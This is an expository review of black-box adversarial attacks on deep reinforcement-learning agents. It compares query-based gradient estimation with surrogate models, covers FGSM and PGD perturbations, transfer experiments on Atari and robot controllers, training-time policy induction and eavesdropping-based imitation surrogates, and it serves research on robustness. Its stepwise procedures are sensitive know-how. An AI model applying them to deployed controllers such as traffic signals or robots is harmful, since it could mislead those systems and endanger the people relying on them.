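# Attacking reinforcement-learning agents by querying them or through a surrogate model: what each costs and what each assumes

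## What the attacker can see and how the cost is counted

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, to act over many steps toward a goal. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behavior to increase the total. Programs trained this way play video games, steer robots and set traffic lights. Most of them now use neural networks, whose output can change when the input is altered too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers first found this weakness in image classifiers. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) used it to attack agents trained to play Atari games. In many of their tests, shifting each pixel by at most a thousandth of its range cut the agent's score by half or more.

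The attacker in those tests had a full copy of the agent's network. An attacker without a copy can query the agent, feeding it inputs and learning from its outputs. Another option is to train a surrogate, a model that the attacker owns and can inspect, then attack the surrogate and rely on the same attack working on the agent. The literature calls both methods "black-box attacks", although they require very different things of the attacker.

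### The agent and the altered observation

The standard model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each move. Often the agent receives only an observation of the state, such as the last four screens of a game. The policy, π, maps an observation to an action or to probabilities over actions. The return is the total reward over an episode, which is one run of the task, and training looks for a policy with a high expected return. Training algorithms usually give later rewards less weight, but Huang and colleagues measured damage by the unweighted sum.

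An attack at deployment does not change the trained policy, which is called the victim. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens in one attacked step. The environment produces an observation s, the attacker replaces it with s + δ, and the victim chooses its action from s + δ. The environment then moves on from its true state under that action. In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026), for example, the controller acts on the altered report, but a false report of a queue at a junction adds no cars to the road. The perturbation δ therefore does harm only when it changes the victim's action.

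The usual limit on δ is that no coordinate of the observation may change by more than ε, the perturbation budget (‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε). The coordinates are pixels if the agent sees pictures, and joint angles or speeds if it controls a robot.

### Gradient attacks

An attacker who holds the victim's parameters can calculate a damaging perturbation directly. The cheapest method is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2014. Let J(θ, s, y) be a loss that grows as the victim, with parameters θ, gives less probability to action y at observation s. The gradient ∇ₛJ contains one number per coordinate, the rate at which the loss responds to that coordinate. The method keeps only the signs:

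δ = ε · sign(∇ₛ J(θ, s, y))

Every coordinate moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were linear in s, no perturbation within the budget could raise it further. Neural networks are only roughly linear, so this perturbation approximates the best one. Computing the perturbation takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

Unlike a classifier, a policy has no dataset of correct answers, so Huang and colleagues took y to be the action the victim ranks highest, which assumes that the victim plays well. Deep Q-networks (DQN) needed a further adjustment. A DQN agent estimates the future reward of each action and takes the action with the largest estimate, so its choice is constant over regions of inputs and the gradient there is zero. Huang and colleagues converted the estimates into smooth probabilities to compute δ, but left the agent's actual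 decisions unchanged.

Projected gradient descent repeats the step on a smaller scale. Starting from s⁽⁰⁾ = s, it computes

s⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Clip( s⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₛ J(θ, s⁽ᵏ⁾, y)) )

where α is the step size and Clip pulls every coordinate back to within ε of the original observation and into the valid range. The gradient can turn along the way, and the method follows it. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used ten steps of ε/10. Schott and colleagues put the typical cost at tens to hundreds of forward and backward passes.

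### An example with four numbers

Suppose a policy observes four numbers, s, and takes action A when the score w·s is positive and action B otherwise. Let w = (2, −1, 1, −2) and s = (0.55, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and suppose an attacker can change each number in s by at most ε = 0.05. The score is 1.1 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.0 = 0.1, so the policy takes A. To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker moves each number by 0.05 against the sign of its weight. An attacker with a surrogate uses the surrogate's signs, which may be wrong.

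| Signs the attacker uses | Perturbation δ | New score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| all correct | (−0.05, +0.05, −0.05, +0.05) | −0.2 | B |
| third wrong | (−0.05, +0.05, +0.05, +0.05) | −0.1 | B |
| first and third wrong | (+0.05, +0.05, +0.05, +0.05) | 0.1 | A |

Each coordinate with the correct sign lowers the score by ε times the size of its weight, and each wrong one raises it by the same amount. With all signs correct, the score drops by 0.05 × 6 = 0.3. If the sign is wrong on the third weight, which has size 1, the drop shrinks to 0.2, which is still enough. If the sign on the first weight is also wrong, the changes cancel and the score stays the same. A surrogate can therefore be a poor copy of the victim and still produce a successful attack, provided it has the right signs on the coordinates with the largest weights.

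Transfer means that a perturbation computed on another model succeeds against the victim. It has to succeed more often than a random perturbation would. In the example, six of the sixteen possible sign patterns make the policy abandon A, three by pushing the score below zero and three by bringing it to exactly zero. Andam and colleagues therefore included a baseline that sets each coordinate to +ε or −ε at random.

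In the query route, the attacker recovers w from the victim itself. The attacker raises one coordinate by a small amount h, lowers it by h, and divides the difference between the two scores by 2h. With h = 0.01, the first coordinate gives scores of 0.12 and 0.08, and 0.04/0.02 = 2, the true weight. Each coordinate takes two queries, so four coordinates take eight and d coordinates take 2d. This procedure, called the central difference, works only if the victim returns scores. If the victim returns only its action, all eight answers are A, because every score is at least 0.08, and the attacker learns nothing about the weights. The attacker must then search for inputs at which the action changes.

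### Where the two routes came from

An attack is white-box if it uses the victim's parameters or gradients, and black-box if it uses neither. Security researchers working on image classifiers developed both black-box routes, querying the victim and using a surrogate model, before anyone applied them to agents. They called the victim an oracle, a term borrowed from cryptography. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) describes a threat model in which the attacker may submit any input to the oracle and see the output.

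The attack in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) needs only the labels that the oracle assigns. The attacker asks for the labels of a few representative images and uses them to train a substitute, the paper's word for a surrogate. The attacker then makes a new image from each old one by a small step along the signs of the substitute's gradient, asks for the new labels, and trains again. Random noise had failed as a source of training inputs. Each round doubles the set, so n starting images and ρ rounds require n·2^ρ queries.

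Their main test was on a classifier of handwritten digits that the company MetaMind hosted online. The attack started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad and used 6,400 labels over six rounds, after which the classifier misread 78.72% of the altered images. Starting instead with 150 images from a standard collection raised the figure to 84.24%. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, three hundred times the limit that halved the Atari scores in the white-box tests. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that substitutes trained with only 800 queries made classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassify 96.19% and 88.94% of their inputs, respectively.

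Papernot and colleagues also studied why transfer works, and their answer matches the four-number example. They compared the signs of the substitute's gradient with those of a victim they had trained themselves. The signs agreed well above chance on the pixels that matter for recognizing a digit, and substitutes that transferred less well agreed with the victim on fewer pixels. A substitute's accuracy predicted transfer less well. In a test on traffic signs, a substitute with 60.12% accuracy transferred as well as, or better than, two with 71.42%.

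*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) estimated the victim's gradient directly from its confidence scores, without a substitute model. Such methods are called "zeroth-order" because they use only a function's values, not its derivatives. Estimating one full gradient by central differences takes 536,406 evaluations for a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels. *ZOO* avoided this by updating 128 coordinates at a time on a coarser version of the image, but still allowed 192,000 single-coordinate gradient estimates per image, or 384,000 evaluations.

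On handwritten digits, the query attack was more reliable than the substitute attacks, but slower in total for five or more images. With any wrong label counting as success, it succeeded every time, while the better of two substitute attacks succeeded 40.6% of the time. The query attack took 1.38 minutes per image, whereas the substitute took 6.16 minutes to train and then 0.002 seconds per image.

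Later work narrowed the gap. In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues made the number of queries depend less on the number of pixels. Schott and colleagues report that attacks now typically take hundreds to thousands of queries per input, whether the victim returns scores or only labels. Some attacks also combine the two routes. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) describes one, LeBA, which keeps querying the victim to update its surrogate.

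### Why a sequence of decisions is different

*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* describes the usual aim in image classification as perturbing each image independently with as few queries as possible. An agent, however, makes hundreds or thousands of decisions in an episode, and the environment does not pause between them. The Atari agents of Huang and colleagues receive four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 coordinates. Estimating the gradient by central differences takes two queries per coordinate, so a single decision would take 56,448 queries. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) rates the plain finite-difference method too slow for real-time use. A surrogate is trained once and reused at every later step, so the training effort is spread over all of them.

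Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so a perturbation computed for one may work on the next, and Pan and colleagues designed attacks that use this similarity. They also observed that only some decisions in an episode are critical, so an attacker who can identify those decisions does not need to perturb the others.

Unlike a wrong label, which is an error in itself, a wrong action matters only through its consequences. Switching from A to B in the example may make no difference to the victim if both lead to the same place, or it may end the episode. Schott and colleagues therefore separate attacks that maximize the immediate change in the victim's decision from attacks that minimize its return. The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, as described above, belong to the first kind. Attacks of the second kind require some knowledge of what actions lead to, usually from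 experience of the environment or a model of it, in addition to what an image attack needs.

Transfer is also less reliable between agents than between image classifiers. Two classifiers of the same images learn from a fixed dataset, whereas an agent gathers its own data as it learns. Huang and colleagues pointed out that even the random starting weights affect which situations an agent meets. Two agents that play a game equally well may have learned to rely on different features. A successful attack also soon takes the victim into situations that rarely occur in undisturbed play, and a surrogate fitted to undisturbed play has had few examples of them to learn from.

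### Three counts

A single figure for "samples" or "queries" hides most of this. Three separate counts are needed to compare attacks on agents:

- environment steps in preparation: interactions with the task or its simulator before the attack begins;
- victim queries in preparation: evaluations of the victim over the same period;
- victim queries per attacked step: evaluations beyond the one through which the victim acts anyway.

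Papernot and colleagues' attack on images of digits uses 6,400 queries in preparation and none per image attacked. Chen and colleagues' attack on large images uses no queries in preparation and up to 384,000 per image. Neither attack uses any environment steps. An attacker who trains a surrogate agent in a simulator may use millions of environment steps without querying the victim.

The first two counts can overlap. When the attacker records the victim's actions as it plays, or disturbs it and watches the result, each environment step includes one evaluation of the victim and so adds to both counts. The burden of each step or query also depends on the system. A simulator step takes a little computing time, while a step of a deployed traffic controller runs at the speed of real traffic. A query to a hosted model may cost money, and a large number of queries may expose the attacker.

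### What attackers must have

The counts measure how much of each resource an attacker uses, but not whether a given attacker has access to it. Papers differ in which resources they list. Pan and colleagues tabulate whether an attack needs the victim's architecture, its parameters, or queries. Their table marks "no" in all three columns for the surrogate attack of Huang and colleagues, although that attack depends on training a second agent in the victim's environment. Andam and colleagues tabulate access to the policy, observations, actions, rewards and environment, but not queries. The same attack can therefore appear to require almost no assumptions in one table and many in the other.

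Nearly every attack that perturbs observations assumes write access to the observation channel, meaning the attacker can place s + δ where the victim will read it. Andam and colleagues explicitly set aside how the attacker gets this access, but they do distinguish it from read access. An attacker who intercepts messages has both, while one who spoofs a satellite-positioning signal may alter a measurement without seeing the original. Write access can also be partial. In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, the attacker can falsify only the queue lengths on its own approach to the junction.

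An attacker may also be able to try inputs repeatedly, which image attacks took for granted. A deployed agent receives one observation, acts, and moves on, so the attacker can't go back and test how it would have responded to a slightly different picture. Repeated trials require a copy of the victim that the attacker can query at will. Pan and colleagues name two realistic cases: a product that ships to customers with the agent inside, and an online service that anyone can call.

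Attacks also differ in whether the attacker sees the agent's scores, actions or rewards. Scores let the attacker estimate gradients, as the example showed, while actions alone reveal only which side of a decision boundary an input lies on. Rewards show whether a perturbation did lasting damage, but they often exist only inside the training software, so an outsider may have to measure something else, such as crashes or waiting times. The traffic-signal attack uses no rewards. Its surrogate learns from logged pairs of an observation and the signal phase the controller chose.

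As Andam and colleagues point out, fitting a surrogate policy requires at least observation–action pairs of this kind, but an attack can work with less. Their own method attacks teams of cooperating agents. It learns to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates, then perturbs the observations so that the predictions fail. It uses no action data, and observations from as few as 1,000 environment steps could be enough. On several tasks it did at least as much damage as an attack through a surrogate trained on observation–action pairs, so less information does not always mean a weaker attack, at least where the victims depend on agreeing with one another.

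Knowledge of the training algorithm matters to an attacker training a surrogate from scratch. Huang and colleagues tested one attacker who knows the algorithm, its settings and the network's architecture but not the random starting weights, and another who doesn't know the algorithm or its settings either. Both cases count as black-box, and both assume access to the environment in which the victim learned. An Atari game can be downloaded for free. For a factory's control system or a specific road junction, the attacker would first have to build a simulator, and any mismatch with the real system could also cause transfer to fail.

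## Surrogates trained in the victim's own environment

An attacker who can run the victim's environment can train a second agent there and use it as the surrogate. The training can take hundreds of millions of environment steps, and perturbations crafted on the surrogate do not always transfer to the victim.

### The Atari experiments of 2017

Huang and colleagues trained agents on each of four games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with DQN and two other algorithms. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) adjusts the probabilities of actions directly and limits how much each update can change them. Asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) plays many copies of the game in parallel and trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate future reward.

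For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights. They kept at most three, all of which had to score within 80% of the maximum at the end of training. They then tried every pairing of the remaining policies as surrogate and victim. An attack ran as follows:

1. Train the surrogate in the game until it plays well.
2. While the victim plays, copy its current observation s and feed it to the surrogate.
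3. Compute a perturbation δ from the surrogate's gradient at s with the fast gradient sign method.
4. Pass s + δ to the victim, let it act, and repeat with the next observation.

Some surrogates differed from their victims only in random seed, while others also differed in training algorithm. All of them had the same network layout and image processing as the victim, so the experiments did not test an attacker who guesses the architecture wrongly.

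Attacks did less damage when the attacker knew less about the victim. White-box attacks lowered the score most, followed by attacks using a surrogate trained with a different seed, then those using a surrogate trained with a different algorithm. Huang and colleagues published the scores as curves rather than numbers, so the ranking is more certain than the size of each gap. In most games, attacks using a surrogate trained with a different algorithm still lowered the score considerably, especially at larger ε.

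The one exception came when Huang and colleagues also tested a limit of εd on the sum of all changes to d pixels (the ℓ1 norm), instead of the usual limit on each pixel. Under this limit, a surrogate trained with a different algorithm did nearly as much damage as the white-box attack in most combinations of game and algorithm. The agents receive 28,224 pixel values between 0 and 1, so ε = 0.001 allows a total change of about 28, enough to turn 28 black pixels white. The attack puts this change into the pixels with the largest gradients. In Pong, it drew a fake ball below the real one.

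Huang and colleagues did not explain the exception. One plausible reason is that a fake ball misleads any agent that follows the ball, whereas the effect of a faint pattern spread over the whole screen depends on the details of one network. The disadvantage for the attacker is that a person could see the fake ball.

An attacker who uses the faint perturbations must be able to write directly to the network's input, after the screen has been converted to decimal numbers. Altering the picture on the screen would not be enough, because ordinary images store 256 levels of brightness, about 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, and rounding to the nearest level erases a change of 0.001.

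### What the training run costs

The attacker does not need to query the victim, either in preparation or at each attacked step, and does not need to see the victim's actions, scores or rewards.

Training the surrogate takes nearly all the computation. Huang and colleagues trained each TRPO and A3C policy for 200 million environment steps (2,000 iterations of 100,000 steps for TRPO and 200 iterations of 1,000,000 steps for A3C), which took one and a half to two days on a rented server. They also trained DQN for two days but didn't report the total number of steps.

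Central differences would need 56,448 victim queries per decision, so two hundred million queries would cover only about 3,500 decisions, which an agent can make in a few episodes. An attacker who has the game and wants to disturb many episodes would probably do better to train the surrogate.

One training run may not produce a usable surrogate, however. In Seaquest, only one of the five A3C policies played well enough to keep. An attacker with the same standard and the same luck would need a billion training steps to get one usable surrogate. With only one A3C policy for Seaquest, Huang and colleagues also could not test transfer between A3C policies trained from different seeds in that game.

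An attacker without access to the environment might train a surrogate to imitate the victim's recorded behavior, as *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (2019) proposes.

### Attacking a DQN agent while it learns

In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) tested whether perturbations transfer between DQN agents. They computed perturbations on one network and applied them to a second network trained on the same stored experience of Pong. More than 70% of the perturbations also affected the second network.

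This test was easier for the attacker than Huang and colleagues' test because both networks learned from the same data. The 70% figure also counts changes in the network's output, not lost points, so it can't be compared with a fall in return.

Behzadan and Munir wanted transfer for a different purpose, which was to make an agent learn a policy of the attacker's choosing. Their target was still in training. A DQN agent learns the value of an action partly from its own estimate of what follows:

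y = r + γ · max Q̂(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next observation, γ is a discount slightly below 1, and the maximum runs over the possible next actions a′. Q̂ is an older copy of the agent's network, which the training program updates periodically. If an attacker alters s′, the agent computes a distorted y and learns from it.

Before the target starts learning, the attacker trains an agent on a reward of the attacker's own, which yields the policy to induce. The attacker also sets up a replica of the target with random weights. Then, at every step of the target's training, the attacker

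- records the observation, the action, the reward and the next observation;
- looks up which action the attacker's policy would take next;
- computes a perturbation that makes the replica rank that action highest;
- shows the target the altered observation and trains the replica on the same experience.

Besides a copy of the game, the attacker therefore needs to see everything the target sees, does and earns throughout training, and to alter each observation before it reaches the target. To make the change in time, Behzadan and Munir suggest predicting the next state, acting faster than the target samples its surroundings, or delaying the observation. The attacker must also know the input format, the reward function and roughly how often the target refreshes Q̂. Behzadan and Munir note that an attacker could estimate an unknown reward function from the target's behavior and guess the architecture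 from the type of input.

Their Pong agent took about 1.5 million training iterations, or 16 hours, to win 51% of the time against a simple computer opponent. An attack that ran throughout this training would observe the target at every step. It would make no separate queries, but unlike the surrogates of Huang and colleagues, it would depend on the target's own behavior.

### Transfer can work in one direction and fail in the other

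*Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) measures how well attacks transfer between controllers for simulated robots. The attack puts the robot in a slightly different physical state once, then lets the controller run undisturbed on correct observations. It succeeds if the robot later falls or breaks another safety rule.

They searched for such states with Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial. Each trial simulates the controller from a candidate state and records how close the robot came to a violation. The search used 40 simulated runs for each state along a trajectory, or 40,000 runs for a trajectory of 1,000 steps. The attacker must therefore be able to run both the simulator and the controller at will.

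The controllers for Hopper, a one-legged robot, came from three algorithms: TRPO, A2C (a variant of A3C whose parallel copies update together) and proximal policy optimization (PPO, a simpler successor to TRPO). Among the failure-inducing states, 98% of those found for PPO and 97% of those found for TRPO also made the A2C controller fail. Only 13% of the states found for A2C and 23% of those found for TRPO made the PPO controller fail.

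An attacker with a PPO surrogate and an A2C victim would thus have succeeded almost every time, while one with an A2C surrogate and a PPO victim would usually have failed. The victim's robustness probably matters, since similarity between the two controllers is the same in both directions and can't explain the difference. When Xiong and colleagues started the robot from random states near a normal trajectory, the A2C controller failed in 1.29% of runs and the PPO controller in 0.41%.

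Even the 13% is about thirty times the PPO controller's failure rate from random states. That comparison probably overstates how well the attack transfers, because each controller moves the robot differently. A state on another controller's trajectory may be unfamiliar, and therefore dangerous, even without a perturbation.

Transfer also varied among the other robots. On the four-legged Ant, the states found for one controller made every other controller fail more than 78% of the time, while transfer was generally weaker on the two-legged HalfCheetah. A success rate measured on one pair of agents may therefore not hold for another pair, or even for the same pair with the surrogate and victim swapped. These percentages are for single changes of physical state, so they do not predict how often an attack that perturbs each observation would transfer.

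### Perturbations that work across states and games

Some evidence suggests that agents share a weakness. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, Korkmaz (2021) looked for directions in which a small shift of the observation sharply lowers an agent's return, while a random shift of the same length has almost no effect.

Korkmaz took one observation from one episode and computed the direction v in which the smallest shift would change the agent's action. She then added the same perturbation to every observation in another episode:

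s* = s′ + κ · v / ‖v‖

Here s′ is the current observation and κ sets the length of the shift. She repeated the test on agents trained with another algorithm and on agents trained on other Atari games. The damaging directions correlated strongly between observations of the same game and, in several cases, between games. Agents trained to resist perturbations shared such directions with ordinary agents.

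Her explanation is that the games contain features that help an agent choose good actions but change greatly when the image changes slightly. Agents that learn separately would then rely on some of the same fragile features, which would explain how perturbations can transfer between agents that started from different weights and saw different data.

An attacker with a fixed perturbation also needs less access, because they add the same pattern to every frame without having to read it first. Huang and colleagues compute a new δ from every frame, so their attacker must read each observation before altering it. If the fixed pattern transfers between games, the attacker may not need the victim's environment either, though Korkmaz found such transfer only in some cases.

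### A surrogate attack from 2026

Ordinary training still produces vulnerable agents. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) used PA-AD (policy adversarial actor-director) to attack Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. PA-AD uses reinforcement learning to choose the change in the victim's action probabilities that would do the most lasting harm, then finds a perturbation that produces it. The attack cut the robot's return from 4,662 to 336, while random noise within the same perturbation budget left it at 4,628.

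The attacks have changed more than the agents they target. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) now serves mainly as a baseline, and newer methods try to lower the return over a whole episode. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, AAT, which learns from recordings of earlier attacks.

In the black-box version, the attacker first trains substitute agents with A2C and two related algorithms, ACER and ACKTR. The attacker then disturbs these agents with random noise and four existing attacks, including FGSM, and records 40,000 episodes. AAT uses the recordings to train a transformer, a neural network that processes sequences, to produce the next perturbation from past observations, actions and perturbations. The network reads the last 5, 10 and 20 steps separately and combines the results. The short window is meant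 to capture the immediate decision, and the longer ones to keep successive perturbations directed at the same goal.

The recordings contain both good and bad perturbations. To favor the good ones, AAT estimates each perturbation's advantage, which is its value to the attacker minus the estimated value of the state in which it was applied. During the attack, another network predicts the highest advantage available in the current state, and the transformer generates a perturbation to match it.

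The estimates come from a substitute, so they may be wrong for the victim, particularly in situations that the recordings rarely cover. He and colleagues therefore compress them:

Ã = A / (1 + λ|A|)

The formula hardly changes small advantages and caps large ones at 1/λ. With λ = 1, an advantage of 0.1 becomes 0.09, while one of 100 becomes 0.99. This prevents a single inflated estimate from dominating training. But the formula preserves the order of the estimates, so if the substitute wrongly ranks one perturbation above another, the error remains.

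He and colleagues also prove that compression improves a lower bound on the attack's performance, but the proof assumes that compression reduces the estimation error enough, which has to be tested experimentally on a real substitute. In Breakout, a DQN victim under the black-box attack scored 35.32 with ordinary advantages and 28.32 with compressed ones. In Chopper Command, the score fell from 693.27 to 568.56. Both are useful gains for the attacker, but AAT was already far ahead of FGSM without compression, so most of its lead must come from something else.

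The table gives the victims' average scores over ten runs. Lower scores mean a stronger attack, and Pong scores range from −21 to 21. "Surrogate" marks the black-box version, in which every method used a substitute agent.

| Game and victim | No attack | FGSM, white-box | FGSM, surrogate | PA-AD, white-box | PA-AD, surrogate | AAT, white-box | AAT, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, DQN | 355.8 | 34.3 | 118.3 | 46.4 | 98.5 | 6.6 | 28.3 |
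| Breakout, PPO | 426.6 | 40.6 | 130.3 | 65.7 | 99.9 | 6.9 | 20.2 |
| Pong, DQN | 19.8 | −20.3 | 18.4 | −21.0 | −10.3 | −21.0 | −18.3 |
| Pong, PPO | 21.0 | −19.6 | 20.3 | −10.1 | −15.7 | −19.9 | −19.0 |
| Chopper Command, DQN | 3,555.8 | 401.3 | 2,015.5 | 789.4 | 893.7 | 408.7 | 568.6 |
| Chopper Command, PPO | 3,842.5 | 469.4 | 2,306.9 | 578.7 | 987.6 | 418.4 | 635.9 |

These figures quantify the gap between white-box and surrogate attacks, which Huang and colleagues had shown only as curves. Against the DQN victim in Breakout, FGSM reduced the score by 90% with the victim's own gradients and by 67% with a surrogate's. In Chopper Command, the reductions were 89% and 43%. In Pong, the white-box attack made the victim go from almost always winning to almost always losing, while the surrogate attack lowered its score by less than 1.5 points.

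The Pong result is much weaker than the 2017 experiments would suggest. A difference in algorithm is probably not the whole reason, because the substitute was an A2C agent and even the A3C victim, whose algorithm is closely related, lost less than one point. He and colleagues gave their substitutes different architectures from the victims, which Huang and colleagues had not done, and this may explain part of the gap. The two groups also limited the perturbations differently, so comparing their results can't show whether it does.

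AAT lost much less effectiveness than FGSM when it used a surrogate instead of the victim's own parameters. With the victim's parameters, the two were about equal in Pong and Chopper Command. With a surrogate, AAT cut the DQN victim's score in Chopper Command by 84%, while FGSM cut it by 43%. PA-AD fell between them in all six rows. Among the older attacks in Breakout, advRL-GAN, which trains an adversary by trial and error, came closest to AAT, with a score of 40.6 against the DQN victim.

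Some of the numbers may be unreliable. PA-AD did more damage to the PPO victim in Pong through a surrogate than with the victim's own parameters, which is hard to explain unless the white-box version had trained poorly. The Qbert results have a more serious problem, because He and colleagues list identical white-box and black-box averages for every method and victim. They give the DQN victim's score under black-box AAT as 50.56 there but 598.55 elsewhere in the paper. The Seaquest and Space Invaders results contain similar repeated averages. The paper's separate sets of AAT results agree almost exactly for the three games in the table, so those results are more reliable.

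AAT still requires the victim's environment, and it requires more preparation. If an episode lasts 1,000 decisions, recording 40,000 episodes takes 40 million environment steps, in addition to training the substitutes. The recordings must also contain successful attacks. In Seaquest, a DQN victim normally scored 2,385. AAT cut this to 360 when trained on attacks that had removed more than 80% of the score, but only to 2,326 when trained on random perturbations.

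During the attack, AAT makes no extra queries to the victim and takes 1.56 milliseconds per perturbation in Pong, compared with 5.3 milliseconds for the FGSM baseline. Its input includes the victim's past actions, so the attacker must be able to see them. The 2017 surrogate attack required only the victim's observations.

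## Surrogates learned by watching the victim

An attacker who cannot run the victim's environment can record the victim's behavior and train a surrogate to imitate it. Schott and colleagues found that most black-box versions of gradient attacks use a surrogate trained this way. This avoids training a second agent, but the surrogate learns only from situations the victim reaches on its own.

### What an eavesdropper can read

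*Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that sends its camera pictures over a wireless network to a server, where an agent chooses an action and returns it on a separate channel. An attacker may be able to intercept and alter the pictures while encryption hides the actions, the rewards or both. The paper defines four levels of access, which determine which surrogate the attacker can train.

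| Level | What the attacker reads | Surrogate | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | observations | next-frame predictor | squared error of the predicted frame |
| SR | observations and rewards | value estimator | Huber loss on the return that followed |
| SA | observations and actions | imitator | cross-entropy on the victim's action |
| SRA | all three | any of these, plus a rule for when to attack | as above |

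The imitator is the most direct surrogate. It takes an observation s and gives each action a a probability p(a | s). For every recorded pair, training reduces the cross-entropy

−log p(a | s)

where a is the action the victim took.

To train the value estimator, the attacker waits for an episode to end and adds up the rewards that followed each observation, with less weight on later ones:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

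The network learns to predict a standardized version of Gₜ from the observation at step t. Training uses the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so a few unusual episodes cannot dominate.

An attacker at level S doesn't know the victim's goal or even how many actions it has. The next-frame predictor learns the policy indirectly. In Breakout, for example, the paddle's movement between frames reveals which action the victim took. The signal is noisier in Seaquest, where fish swim across the screen whatever the victim does.

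Two of these models never choose an action, yet Inkawhich and colleagues expected perturbations to transfer from them. They argued that a surrogate only needs a loss whose gradient with respect to the observation is roughly proportional to the victim's, even if the two models' decision boundaries differ. The attacker cannot check this without the victim's gradient, so they have to pick a task that probably uses the same features of the image.

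With an imitator, the fast gradient method uses the top-ranked action as its target, as before. The other two models output numbers, and using the output itself as the target would make both the error and its gradient zero. Inkawhich and colleagues therefore use the output plus a small constant as the target. If the constant is positive, a perturbation increases the error by lowering the output. An attack through the value estimator is then meant to lower the estimated value of the position, which may not change the victim's action.

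### The cost of the recording

The victims were DQN and PPO agents for Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. To train a surrogate, Inkawhich and colleagues recorded a buffer of 100,000 labeled observations as the victim played, trained on it for 30 passes in batches of 64, and then recorded a new buffer. They stopped at 2.5 million training iterations.

If one iteration processes one batch, a buffer lasts about 46,900 iterations and the whole run uses about 53 buffers, or 5.3 million recorded steps. That is less than 3% of the 200 million steps that Huang and colleagues used for each TRPO or A3C policy. But the attacker cannot speed up the recording, and a victim that makes 15 decisions a second would take about four days to produce that many steps.

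Each recorded step adds to both preparation counts, but the attack needs no further queries. Inkawhich and colleagues also gave the imitator a different architecture from the victim's, so the attacker did not have to guess the architecture correctly.

### Why an attack has to beat plain noise

A lower score under a surrogate attack does not prove that the attack transferred, because the victim might have failed under any disturbance of that size. Comparing that score with the victim's score under random noise of equal size controls for this.

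A linear policy shows how much more a gradient attack could achieve than random noise. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of d coordinates and all weights have the same size w. Changing every coordinate by ε with the correct sign shifts the score by εdw. With random signs, most of the changes cancel and the typical shift is ε√d·w. Correct signs therefore shift the score √d times as far, which is 2 times for four coordinates and 168 times for the 28,224 coordinates of an Atari observation. Unequal weights reduce this advantage. An attack on images should thus beat noise easily if its gradient is reasonably accurate, while an attack on four numbers has a much smaller possible advantage.

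Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, compared random noise with FGSM on an A3C agent playing Pong. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel did little harm, but noise of up to 0.05 severely lowered the score. FGSM, using the agent's own gradients, succeeded with perturbations between 0.001 and 0.005.

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports the same comparison for A2C agents in four games. The table gives average scores under random noise and under gradient attacks with the same budget. The ranges cover three choices of loss function.

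| Game | ε | No attack | Random noise | One-step attacks | Ten-step attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 0.006 | 13,564 | 14,394 | 156 to 193 | 341 to 437 |
| Pong | 0.008 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 to −20.8 |
| Space Invaders | 0.014 | 634 | 459 | 109 to 183 | 133 to 148 |
| BeamRider | 0.014 | 15,222 | 14,939 | 208 to 529 | 248 to 586 |

Noise barely changed the score in three of the games but cut it by about a quarter in Space Invaders. Without this control, a reader would attribute that drop to the attack.

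Inkawhich and colleagues found that their agents lost much of their score under small uniform noise. They attributed this to the training data, because Atari frames lack the noise, partly hidden objects and lighting changes found in photographs, and an agent can overfit to clean images. They therefore trained a second set of agents with uniform noise added to the frames. These agents withstood noise and still played about as well on clean frames, and the researchers report attacks only on this second set.

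Hardening the victims in this way probably also made the attacks more difficult. When Kos and Song kept training an agent on noisy frames, it also became resistant to some levels of FGSM.

### How the three surrogates compared

Inkawhich and colleagues attacked every frame over ten episodes at each of five budgets. For comparison, they trained a surrogate agent with the same design as the victim in the environment, and treated it as the upper bound for a transfer attack. They published the scores as curves, so the exact differences aren't available.

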